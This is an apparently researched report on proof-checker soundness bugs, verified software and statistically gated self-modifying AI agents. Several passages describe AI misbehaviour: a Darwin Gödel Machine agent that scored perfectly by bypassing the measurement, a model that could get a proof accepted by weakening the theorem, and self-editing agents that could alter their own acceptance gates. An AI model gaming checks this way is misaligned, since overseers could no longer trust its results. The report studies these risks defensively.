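Carneiro also found an error in the old paper's proof that an expression has only one type (apart from types that the kernel treats as equal). The proof sorted derivations into levels and assumed that substituting one expression into another gives a result at the higher of their two levels, but the level can be as high as their sum. He could still prove consistency another way, but the claim about types became a conjecture, and he needs some form of it to prove the checker correct. Carneiro (2025) still could not confidently say that the informal arguments were free of errors.

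Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a proof checker for Lean, written in Lean so that people can prove theorems about its code. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The later conference version of *Lean4Lean* reports proofs about the typing rules and some representative parts of the checker. The work also uncovered a soundness bug in the official kernel, which the developers fixed.

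Much remains unproved, and Carneiro names inductive types as the largest theoretical gap. These are types defined by clauses, like "derivable" in the Lean proof about MU. According to *Lean4Lean* (2026), the abstract of a January 2026 talk, nobody had yet formalised the soundness proof for Lean's logic. Even if the project were finished, it could not prove Lean's soundness in Lean without extra assumptions.

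Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found an expression that Lean's rules keep simplifying forever, so Lean4Lean's checks are also not guaranteed to end on their own. The checker therefore reports an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. This limit may cause it to reject a correct proof, but it is high enough for all of Mathlib.

MetaRocq is a similar project for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. According to Carneiro's 2024 paper, MetaRocq's correctness proof assumes that simplifying an expression in Rocq's logic always ends. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so Rocq should not be able to prove the assumption. MetaRocq also assumed the correctness of the guard checker, the part of Rocq that tests whether recursive definitions are acceptable. This is a significant gap because the guard checker has caused soundness bugs in the past.

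### The faults of 2026

In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least five faults that made it possible to prove False. AI models helped find most of them, perhaps all.

| Fixed in | Fault | Who found it | Did other checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | The kernel accepted certain definitions with unbound variables | Patrick Hulin, using GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, checking the proof in a separate process |
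| 4.32.2, 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on nested inductive types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Only an up-to-date version of nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | The answer to an equality test could depend on earlier tests | Daniel Selsam, using OpenAI's internal models | Yes, nanoda |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | The kernel misjudged whether some expressions were propositions | Daniel Selsam, using OpenAI's internal models | Not nanoda |
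| 4.33.1, 21 August | A 32-bit counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Daniel Selsam, using OpenAI's internal models | Yes, nanoda |

Nanoda is an independent kernel for Lean, written in Rust. The first fault gave attackers little new ability. Lean (2026) explained in the notes for version 4.32.1 that exploiting it required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and that such a program already had simpler ways to get bad proofs accepted.

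The second fault became public on 25 July, when Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that both Lean and nanoda accepted. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, and the developers proposed a fix within an hour. In an account quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers trace the result to two unrelated bugs.

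When one inductive type appears inside another, Lean's kernel constructs an auxiliary type. This construction dropped some parameters, and the kernel never checked them. Nanoda checked them, but a version from the previous week failed to check a type name in another kind of expression. The false proof put an expression with the wrong type name in a parameter that Lean's kernel did not check.

Using two checkers therefore helps less than it would if bad proofs triggered their faults only by chance. If each checker independently accepted one bad proof in a thousand, both would accept only one in a million. But someone who knows a fault in each can sometimes build a proof that exploits both. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

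Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over its treatment of inductive types. Writing a checker in a language that supports proofs does not protect the parts that nobody has proved correct. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that nested inductive types are among the last parts that Lean4Lean has yet to formalise.

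The equality fault involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test never wrongly returns "yes", but it misses some equalities. It might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so it could return "no" for a and c at first and "yes" later. An attacker could use this change to make the kernel construct an inconsistent rule for an inductive type, even though every "yes" was correct. In Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, the developers describe a repair that makes each result depend only on the two expressions being compared.

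They also added a check on the rules the kernel generates for inductive types, which it had previously installed unchecked. According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0, the three faults Selsam reported require deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people who only check their own work. An AI that generates proofs can be such a source. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

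A correct kernel would not prevent every false result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 accepted because of a fault in a function that cuts up strings. The security firm found the fault with GPT-5.6 and stresses that it is not in the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a tactic report success although the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. It also warns about native_decide, a tactic that proves a statement quickly by running compiled code. This adds the whole compiler to the code that must be trusted, and people have used compiler bugs to prove False.

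Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. A small logic makes such bugs easier to rule out. The kernels of HOL Light and Candle have no special rules for inductive types. Both provers construct these types from ordinary definitions, which the proof by Kumar and colleagues covers. Lean's kernel handles inductive types directly, and nobody has yet verified that part of it.

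## Verified software in use: the faults found and the cost of change

People have also used proof assistants to verify compilers, servers and operating-system kernels. Others have since tested these programs rigorously, and the developers have kept changing them. Most of the faults the testers found were in code or assumptions that the proofs did not cover. For one kernel, the developers published how much work it took to restore the proof after each kind of change.

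### Testing compilers with random programs

A compiler translates source code into machine code, so a fault in the compiler can introduce errors into a program whose source code is correct. CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language, and its developers proved that the code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of CompCert and ten other compilers, five of them commercial.

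The testers' tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The testers compiled the same program with several compilers, ran each compiled version and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the others, that compiler was probably at fault.

Each test program must have only one right answer, though nobody has to know it in advance. This is difficult to ensure in C because the language standard lists 191 kinds of error, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which a program may do anything, and 52 other points on which compilers may differ. Csmith analyses each piece of code as it generates it, discards pieces that could cause these problems, and adds checks that run with the program.

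In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

They traced CompCert's wrong code to two places:

- Six bugs were in the front end, the part that first reads the C code, which the proof did not yet cover. One made CompCert treat a comparison of signed numbers as unsigned, so that a true comparison came out false.
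- Two bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description omitted the fact that one instruction has only 16 bits for a certain number, so CompCert sometimes produced a number that did not fit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the result.

Csmith mainly tests the middle of a compiler, which rewrites a program to make it faster. It found bugs there in every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler that Csmith could not get to produce wrong code, after about six years of processor time. CompCert's main developer had by then extended the verified part, partly because of the six front-end bugs.

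The totals do not rank the compilers fairly, because the team spent most of its effort on GCC and LLVM, whose developers responded to bug reports. Csmith also never generates floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, so it did not test how CompCert handles them. But the team tested CompCert heavily too, and without the proof it is hard to explain why only CompCert's verified part was free of the bugs found in every other compiler.

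### Where three verified servers failed

A distributed system is a group of computers that have to keep consistent records even when messages go missing and machines crash. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft specify how to do this, but they are notoriously hard to implement. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and ran it with a tool that duplicated and reordered messages and interrupted writes to disk.

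They found 16 bugs:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Connecting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet (Paxos) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi (Raft) | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar (a replicated data store) | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. None was in the implementation of a protocol. In Verdi's shim layer, for example, the code could read a client's request only if it arrived in one piece, so the server crashed when the operating system delivered a request in several. Verdi also deleted its old copy of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

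One of Verdi's crashes happened in code generated from the verified part. A function that lists the entries missing from another server's log calls itself once per entry. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory reserved for them. The function is mathematically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

The bug in IronFleet's specification matters most when the system is modified. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet correctly carries it out only once, but its specification does not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection by changing seven lines, and the verifier accepted the result. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that linearizability, the property they had proved, does not include this protection as they understand the term. Whether or not the omission counts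 as a bug, a later change could remove the protection and still pass verification.

Two of the tool bugs together made IronFleet's build tool approve every program, including one that asserted a plain falsehood. The build tool stopped reading the verifier's report at the line that gave the number of errors, so it missed a later line reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

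For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, with at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have more features and far more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) argues that verified systems should instead be compared with systems checked by other techniques for the same money. This is a fair objection to the claim that verification is the best use of a budget, but it does not affect the findings about where the bugs were.

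Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a gap in the specification or the verifier hides that mistake. The connecting code has no such second check.

### A compression library verified in Lean

In 2026, testers found faults in similar places in lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files in the zlib, gzip and ZIP formats. Its main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the data is within a size limit.

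The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs with generated inputs. The tests revealed no memory errors in the library's own code, but they revealed two bugs in code the proofs did not cover. One was in the unverified code for reading archives and allowed an attacker to make the program unusable. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs to run.

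The runtime bug was in the calculation of how much memory to reserve when reading a file. If the request was large enough, the calculation overflowed and the program could write beyond the memory it had reserved. Lean (2026) lists the fix in the notes for version 4.29.1, released on 14 April. The developers also changed similar calculations so that an overflow stops the program.

The theorem guarantees less than a user might assume. A library that left every file unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy it, so it does not imply that files get smaller. It also applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed, whereas an attacker would supply a file made some other way. Further theorems could cover both points, but someone has to think of stating them.

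### What the seL4 proof cost

The seL4 microkernel has the fullest record of the work that verified software requires. Its developers proved that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, the original kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or roughly 27 lines for each verified line of C.

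*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to develop and the proof took 20.5. About 9 of the person-years spent on the proof went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

The kernel's proof had two steps, first from the specification to a detailed prototype and then from the prototype to the C code. The first step took 8 person-years, and 80% of that effort went into proving invariants, such as the rule that every reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected type. The second step was much easier because it needed no new invariants about the C code.

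Verifying the kernel's C code also uncovered 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on another version of the kernel had found before verification began in earnest. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the prototype, but some could crash the kernel or let an attacker in.

Besides its assumptions about the assembly code, start-up code and hardware already mentioned, the proof also relies on an assumption about virtual memory. This mechanism keeps programs out of each other's memory, but it can also affect the kernel's own access to memory. seL4's developers worked out by hand what the kernel must do to keep that access normal, then proved that it does so. Isabelle, which they used for the proof, cannot detect a condition they forgot to include.

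The proof that seL4 keeps secrets confidential applies only if users switch off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers must repeatedly check their devices for events. Not every property holds on every platform, and seL4's website warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't describe.

### The price of each change

After finishing the main proof in 2009, the team kept it up to date as the kernel changed. A program rechecks all the proofs after every change and identifies the parts that no longer pass. The costs that Klein and colleagues report, including some from before 2009, vary enormously:

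| Change | Size of the change | Work to restore or extend the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | about 1 day to write | 2–3 days |
| A system call that runs a short series of existing calls | 1 day to design and write | less than a quarter of a person-month |
| A fast route for common messages between programs | a substantial optimisation | about 5 person-months |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
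| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype changed, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |

The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how much proof work a change needs. The reply permissions were a small addition, but they took 17% of the original proof effort. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted permissions only under carefully controlled conditions. The kernel creates a reply permission whenever a program sends a message that needs an answer, and deletes it after one use. The team therefore had to prove that creating and deleting a permission was safe on many new paths through the code. Some of the required conditions were false on those paths, so the team had to treat special cases separately or change invariants, and each changed invariant needed a new proof for the whole kernel.

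By contrast, the interrupts, page tables and address spaces added far more code but left the existing invariants almost unchanged. Most of the work went into new invariants, which the team had to prove for old operations as well as new ones. In the same way, anyone who added an invariant for the MIU-system would have to check it against every rule.

The effort of proof also discourages changes. In 2014 the verified fast route for messages took 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version took 188. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but small gains for particular processors do not always justify the work. They also accepted interrupt-handling delays about ten times longer than seemed achievable, because shorter delays would have required invariants that are hard to prove.

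However, Klein and colleagues report that one otherwise common kind of change, fixing implementation bugs, no longer occurs in the verified kernel.

### Reusing an old proof

Wilcox's team verified the Raft protocol with Verdi. In their slides, *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol*, Wilcox, Anton and colleagues (2016) treat re-verification as inevitable. Two techniques can save verifiers from starting again after each change.

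Proof repair keeps the old proof and replaces only the parts that fail. If a program stores the same data in a new form, a tool may be able to repair the proof automatically by converting between the forms wherever the proof mentions the data. If the change breaks an invariant, someone has to find a new one and revise every argument that used the old one. If the change makes the theorem false, no repair exists. A failed check does not show which case applies, because an old proof can fail even when its theorem is still true.

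Regression verification compares the new program with the old one. If both always give the same output, every proved property of the old program's outputs holds for the new program too, and nobody needs to touch the old proof. For example, suppose the old program calculates f(n) by these rules:

- f(0) = 0
- f(n) = f(n − 1) + 2 for larger n

The new program calculates g(n) in the same way, except that its second rule is g(n) = 2 + g(n − 1). Both programs return 0 when n is 0. If they agree on n − 1, they also agree on n, because the order of addition does not matter. They therefore agree on every number.

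A tool can find this argument by matching each call in one program with a call in the other. If the new program returns 2n directly, it is still correct but contains no call to match, so the tool needs a separate proof that f(n) = 2n. By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function.

In practice, a more serious limit is that most changes are meant to change what a program does. After someone adds a feature, the two versions should agree only on inputs that the feature does not affect, and the program's behavior on other inputs needs a new proof. Even versions that agree on every output can differ in time or memory use. A new version could return the same lists as the old one and still run out of memory, as Verdi did.

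The seL4 team reused its proof that the C code can do only what the specification allows. Because of that proof, many properties proved about the specification also hold for the code. The team used this to prove that programs cannot alter data without permission, which took only 7.4 person-months.

Confidentiality does not carry over so easily from a specification to a program. Suppose a specification lets a program output either 0 or 1. A program that outputs a secret bit meets this specification but reveals the secret. The team therefore rewrote the specification to leave no such choices visible to users. Rewriting it and repairing the proofs this broke took 18.5 person-months, almost as much as the 20.4 for the confidentiality proof itself. Klein and colleagues still considered this worthwhile, because they estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

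### Proof maintenance by language models

A language model can try to repair a broken proof using the changed program and the error message, and try again whenever the proof checker rejects an attempt. Bad attempts only waste time, unless the checker has a soundness bug like those in Lean.

The model must also not change the theorem. It could easily get a proof accepted by weakening the statement, for instance by adding an assumption that excludes the difficult inputs. The checker will accept the proof because the weaker theorem is true. So even if nobody reads the proofs, someone has to review changes to specifications, or the software has to block them.

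Work on lean-zip shows how much a model can now contribute. The slides *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) list Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, as the project's author and say that Anthropic's Claude Code contributed in about 660 sessions. The project accepted about 653 changes between 19 February and 22 April 2026. A presentation by Lean (2026) claims that a general-purpose AI "autonomously converted" zlib to Lean and proved the code correct, but these figures don't make clear how much direction Morrison gave the model.

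lean-zip took two months and seL4 took years, but the tasks differ. A compression function turns one string of bytes into another, and its main theorem fits in a few lines. A kernel keeps permanent records that all its operations can change, and most of the work on seL4's proof went into invariants about such records. The figures for lean-zip also do not separate repairs to old proofs from work on new proofs, so they are evidence that a model can help build a verified program quickly, but weaker evidence about how much work it takes to maintain one.

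The developers of Cedar, Amazon's language for writing rules about who may access what, release a new version only if its model, proofs and tests are all up to date. The model is written in Lean and the production code in Rust. Because the proofs cover only the model, the tests run random inputs through the model and the production code and compare the results. This restricts which modifications are released, but people still propose them and decide what the proofs should establish.

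### Changes chosen to suit the proof

The effort figures reported for seL4 come from changes that its developers selected. One developer wrote on the project's mailing list that changing something central "might invalidate a lot of the proof", which had rarely happened so far. The team tries to pick changes that fit the way the kernel works, and some experimental features have long gone unverified. The published figures therefore probably understate the effort an arbitrary change would take.

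These cases are good evidence that a proof can survive years of modification by people who understand it and plan their changes around it. A system that redesigned itself might not change in this way. If it replaced its main data structures, the invariants about them would no longer apply, and proving new ones could take as much work as verifying a new system. The seL4 team estimated that verifying a new kernel of similar size would take 6 person-years. AI models may greatly reduce the work such proofs require, but lean-zip does not test this, because its developers never asked the model to redesign a system with many interacting parts and adapt the proof to the new design.

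Reducing the work needed for proofs would not help with requirements that the specification omits. In the IronFleet experiment, researchers deliberately removed the protection against repeated requests. A program searching only for faster versions of itself could find the same change, since skipping the check saves a little work on every request. A gate that relied on IronFleet's specification would accept that change.

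## Experiments with AI agents that rewrite their own code

Since 2025, researchers have built AI agents that edit their own software, usually a program wrapped around a large language model. These agents do not have to prove anything about their edits. Each new version is tested, then kept or discarded under a fixed rule based on the result. Some rules have a statistical guarantee that limits the chance of accepting a change that only looked good by luck.

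### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the proof requirement of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help without making restrictive assumptions about the system. For example, a testing tool that seems helpful can confuse a programming agent if the tool was tuned for a different set-up. The effect depends on the language model's training and on the task, and nobody has axioms that describe either well enough.

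The system starts with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and view or overwrite files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. High scores and few offspring make an agent a more likely choice, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
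3. The new agent attempts some programming tasks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing Python projects, it gets 10 tasks at first, 50 more if it can still edit code, and another 140 if it ranks among the best.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Step 4 is very permissive, because an agent can join the archive with a lower score than its parent. Twice in the SWE-bench run, an ancestor of the eventual best agent scored below its own parent. A version of the system that kept only the latest working agent made less progress. The archive also keeps older versions, so a bad change cannot destroy a good agent.

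After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned, for instance, to replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. When the first agent made all the changes to the agents' code, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents had become better at modifying agents.

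The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used to guide the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark, so its search score was too high. The first agent did about equally well on both, so the 50 tasks were not easier in general. The gap is probably due to selection, because the top scorer among many agents tends to be one that was lucky or happened to suit those tasks.

However, much of the gain was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which was not used in its development. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. But in a separate experiment, one agent got a perfect score by bypassing the measurement instead of solving the intended problem.

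The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a score for a whole clade (an ancestor and its descendants). Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

### Telling improvement from luck

Because language models give varying answers, a new version of an agent will outscore the old one in nearly half of all comparisons even if the change has no effect. A "greedy" gate, which accepts any higher score, will accept the change in those cases.

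In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) used two benchmarks of questions about texts and one of programming problems to test agents that edited their own prompts, tools and other components. On average, 45.59% of the changes that a greedy gate accepted were not improvements.

Testing each change at the usual 5% error rate doesn't solve the problem, because the risk of error adds up over many changes, as in Yudkowsky's argument for using proofs. If 40 useless changes each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes.

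In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) set an error budget, such as 5%, for the total chance of *ever* accepting a change that is not an improvement. Each attempt to get a change accepted uses up part of the budget, whether or not it succeeds. In one of their schedules, attempt number k may use 5% divided by k(k + 1), so the total after k attempts is 5% × k/(k + 1), which never reaches 5%. The chance of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within the budget even if the attempts influence one another.

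The second part is a test that remains valid no matter when one stops it. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets half their money on the new version at every task. The money grows by half if only the new version solves the task, shrinks by half if only the old version does, and otherwise stays the same.

If the new version is no better than the old one, the gambler cannot expect to profit, whatever rule they use for stopping. The chance of ever reaching $40 is therefore at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, since otherwise a gambler who stopped at $40 would end up with more than $1 on average. This is a case of Ville's inequality. The gate can check the result after every task and accept the change as soon as the money reaches the required amount. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each extra check gives the change another chance to pass by luck.

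The table applies both ideas to a budget of 5%. The last column gives the fewest tasks that could be enough, which is the number needed if the new version solves all of them and the old version solves none.

| Attempt | Share of budget | Total used | Money needed | Wins needed, with no losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | $40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% | $120 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% | $240 | 14 |
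| 10 | 0.045% | 4.55% | $2,200 | 19 |
| 40 | 0.003% | 4.88% | $32,800 | 26 |

An obvious improvement can still pass at the 40th attempt, since 26 wins are not many more than 10. A slight improvement, which wins only a little more often than it loses, is much less likely to pass.

The third ingredient is a certificate for each accepted change. Before the test, the gate freezes both versions, the scoring rule and the method of drawing tasks, and it records how much of the budget the attempt will use. It installs the new version only if that exact version passed the test. It also records failed and interrupted attempts, so restarting the program does not reset the budget.

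If every certificate is valid and the scoring method doesn't change, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is an improvement and that the agent's true average score never falls. This guarantee is weaker than the Gödel machine's target theorem because each certificate compares only two versions of the agent, using one scoring method.

### What the error budget costs

Wu and colleagues first tested their gate on a task small enough to know all the right answers. A program estimated 36 integrals, and the changes altered how finely it divided up each one. The gate saw only randomly drawn tasks, but the researchers could calculate exactly whether a change was an improvement. They ran 2,000 series of 40 rounds for each gate:

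| Gate | Series with at least one bad acceptance | Final share of tasks solved | Comparisons per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short screening test only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a 5% budget for all changes | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Careful testing clearly helped here, but the budget did no better than separate 5% tests. When the researchers required more accurate integrals, even the short screening test made no errors and led to the same final result with less computation.

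In simulations with artificial scores, the budget reduced errors. Between 0.15% and 0.20% of series contained a bad acceptance, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with separate 5% tests. But nearly all the bad acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, which do little harm, and it also blocked more real improvements. When the improvements were smallest, it allowed about 0.3 useful changes per series, compared with 1.3 with separate tests.

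The gate becomes stricter with each attempt. For example, a new version might win 55% of comparisons and lose 45%. With a limit of 512 comparisons, one of Wu and colleagues' betting tests accepts this version 28.7% of the time at an error rate of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time if it is the tenth attempt under the budget. No test with the same limits could accept it more than 14.6% of the time on that tenth attempt. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each attempt is limited in a certain way, such a gate will eventually stop accepting changes. Allowing more data for later attempts can avoid this.

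In their one short experiment with a trained model, a neural network learned to sort photographs into 100 categories, and each proposed change was a copy trained further with a different setting. For each decision, the gate drew 25,000 photographs at random and used a standard test with a fixed sample size instead of the betting test. The gate accepted the first change because only the new model was right on 3,941 photographs and only the old model on 954. The second candidate had scored 0.43 percentage points better on the data used to choose it. The gate rejected it because only the candidate was right on 401 photographs and only the model it would replace on 405.

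On photographs set aside for a final check, the accepted model scored 77.35%, compared with 65.36% for the original. The rejected model scored 77.39%, so rejecting it lost only 0.04 percentage points. These results show that the procedure can run, but two decisions are too few to estimate how often it would make mistakes over a long series.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count several earlier results as certified. In one, the average gain over 25 paired training runs was 2.35 points, but the statistical bounds did not rule out a loss. So a certificate can also be wrong because someone misapplied the test, and the error budget does not include that risk.

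### Tolerating a few bad changes

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, instead limits the expected proportion of bad changes among those it accepts. Each acceptance makes later tests easier to pass. After nine accepted changes, the same amount of the budget allows a test up to ten times as lenient as at the start. A language model also assesses each proposal beforehand and can assign more of the budget to promising ones.

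In the experiments, 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted were not improvements, compared with 45.59% for the greedy gate. The largest drop in an agent's score during a run averaged 0.05 points with TRUST and 4.96 with the greedy gate. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the gates that Gao and colleagues compared, at 24.84 points. Their theorem assumes that reusing test tasks makes new versions look better by no more than a chosen amount.

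Limiting the proportion of bad changes is reasonable if each one lowers the score by a point or two that a later change can recover. It is a poor rule for irreversible harm, because the first bad change then matters as much as the overall proportion.

The guarantee also lets the user tolerate a small loss per change. If the tolerance is one point, ten accepted changes can each lose 0.9 points without counting as errors, for a total loss of nine points. Wu and colleagues note that in 2021 Feng and others studied this kind of gradual decline in updates to medical prediction models and called it "bio-creep".

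### SEA

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds these gates into a larger architecture called SEA, which has four layers:

- A language model, which stays frozen.
- A small adapter that steers the model. In the reported runs it only chose among a set of instructions, and nobody trained its weights.
- A harness of prompts, tools and other code, which the agent can change.
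- Controllers that decide on changes to the adapter and the harness, and record each decision against a fixed error budget.

The controller for changes to the harness uses the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate and adds two corrections. One accounts for the difference between the data that justified a change and the data the changed agent produces. The other checks whether conditions are shifting.

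A gate can only choose among behaviors the frozen model already produces, so it can't help when the model always fails a task in the same way. SEA therefore also searches for solutions, guided by tests that the model writes from the bug description. SEA keeps a test only if the unrepaired program fails it. The benchmark's own tests are used only for the final measurement.

Sengupta ran SEA with four language models on 52 SWE-bench tasks. The choice of model made the largest difference. For two strong models, he compared the full system with a control in which the added mechanisms did nothing. The full system solved 28 tasks with one model and 34 with the other, compared with 24 and 29 for the control.

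These are single runs, and Sengupta leaves the variation between runs to future work. The increases would not have passed a strict gate. Even if the full system lost none of the tasks that the control solved, the probability of five wins and no losses when neither system is better is 1 in 32, or about 3.1%. This is above the 2.5% allowed for the first attempt in the table above.

SEA relies on published guarantees that assume the tasks, the evaluation and the available components do not depend on the agent. In SEA they do, and Sengupta treats whether the guarantees still hold as an open conjecture. SEA's certificates are useful records of the evidence for each change, but nobody has proved that the whole system stays within its error budget.

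### The parts that stay fixed

| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the agent's code, including its prompts and tools | the language model, the archive and the choice of parents |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | the model, training procedure or program under test | the scoring, the gate, access to the test data and the budget records |
| TRUST | prompts, memory, tools and workflows | the language model, the proposer of changes and the gate |
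| SEA | the harness and the choice of steering instructions | the language model and the error budget |

These guarantees depend heavily on the parts that stay fixed. Wu and colleagues state that a change to the gate or the score needs a separate argument, because a certificate issued under the old rule does not cover it. Like Milawa, the Statistical Gödel Machine avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to approve a new standard for judging changes.

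According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. If such an edit can change the gate, a certificate for an earlier change does not guarantee anything about what the new gate will accept.

### Changes that raise the score and undermine learning

In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study an agent that makes a change to itself only after proving that the change immediately increases its utility. They show that a series of such changes can destroy the conditions under which the agent can learn reliably from data, even if every proof is correct.

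The argument uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of the capacity of a family of prediction rules. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which the family has a rule matching every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "yes from this number upwards" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for a single number but cannot, for example, answer yes for 3 and no for 5. A family that includes every possible table of answers has unlimited capacity. It can match any data, so a perfect match is no evidence that the next answer will be right.

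Classical learning theory guarantees that, with enough examples, a learner comes close to the best rule in its family, whatever the source of the data. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds when an agent modifies itself if and only if the set of all rules it could reach through its changes has limited capacity.

The October 2025 version of the paper states the limit for each reachable family separately. A revised version requires the limit to hold for all of them combined, because separate limits are not enough. For example, a family with only one rule has a capacity of 0, but an agent that can switch between such families may be able to reach every possible rule. Checking each family separately misses this combined effect, as with the two rules about the letter E in the MIU-system.

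They also describe an agent that destroys its own guarantee. Its utility rewards a good fit to the data so far and gives a small bonus for extra capacity, and it can always add capacity without worsening the fit. Each addition provably raises its utility, so its capacity grows without limit. The bonus makes this theorem easy to prove, and a designer could leave it out, but the guarantee can still fail if nothing prevents capacity from growing.

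The remedy they propose, Two-Gate, accepts a change only if it passes two checks:

- The new version makes clearly fewer errors on separate validation data, by a margin that covers the uncertainty of the measurement and a required improvement.
- The new family of rules stays inside a larger family of limited capacity, which the designer chose before seeing the validation data.

With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least the required improvement. This also caps the number of changes. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule within the limit has an error rate of 10%, and each change must lower it by at least one percentage point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

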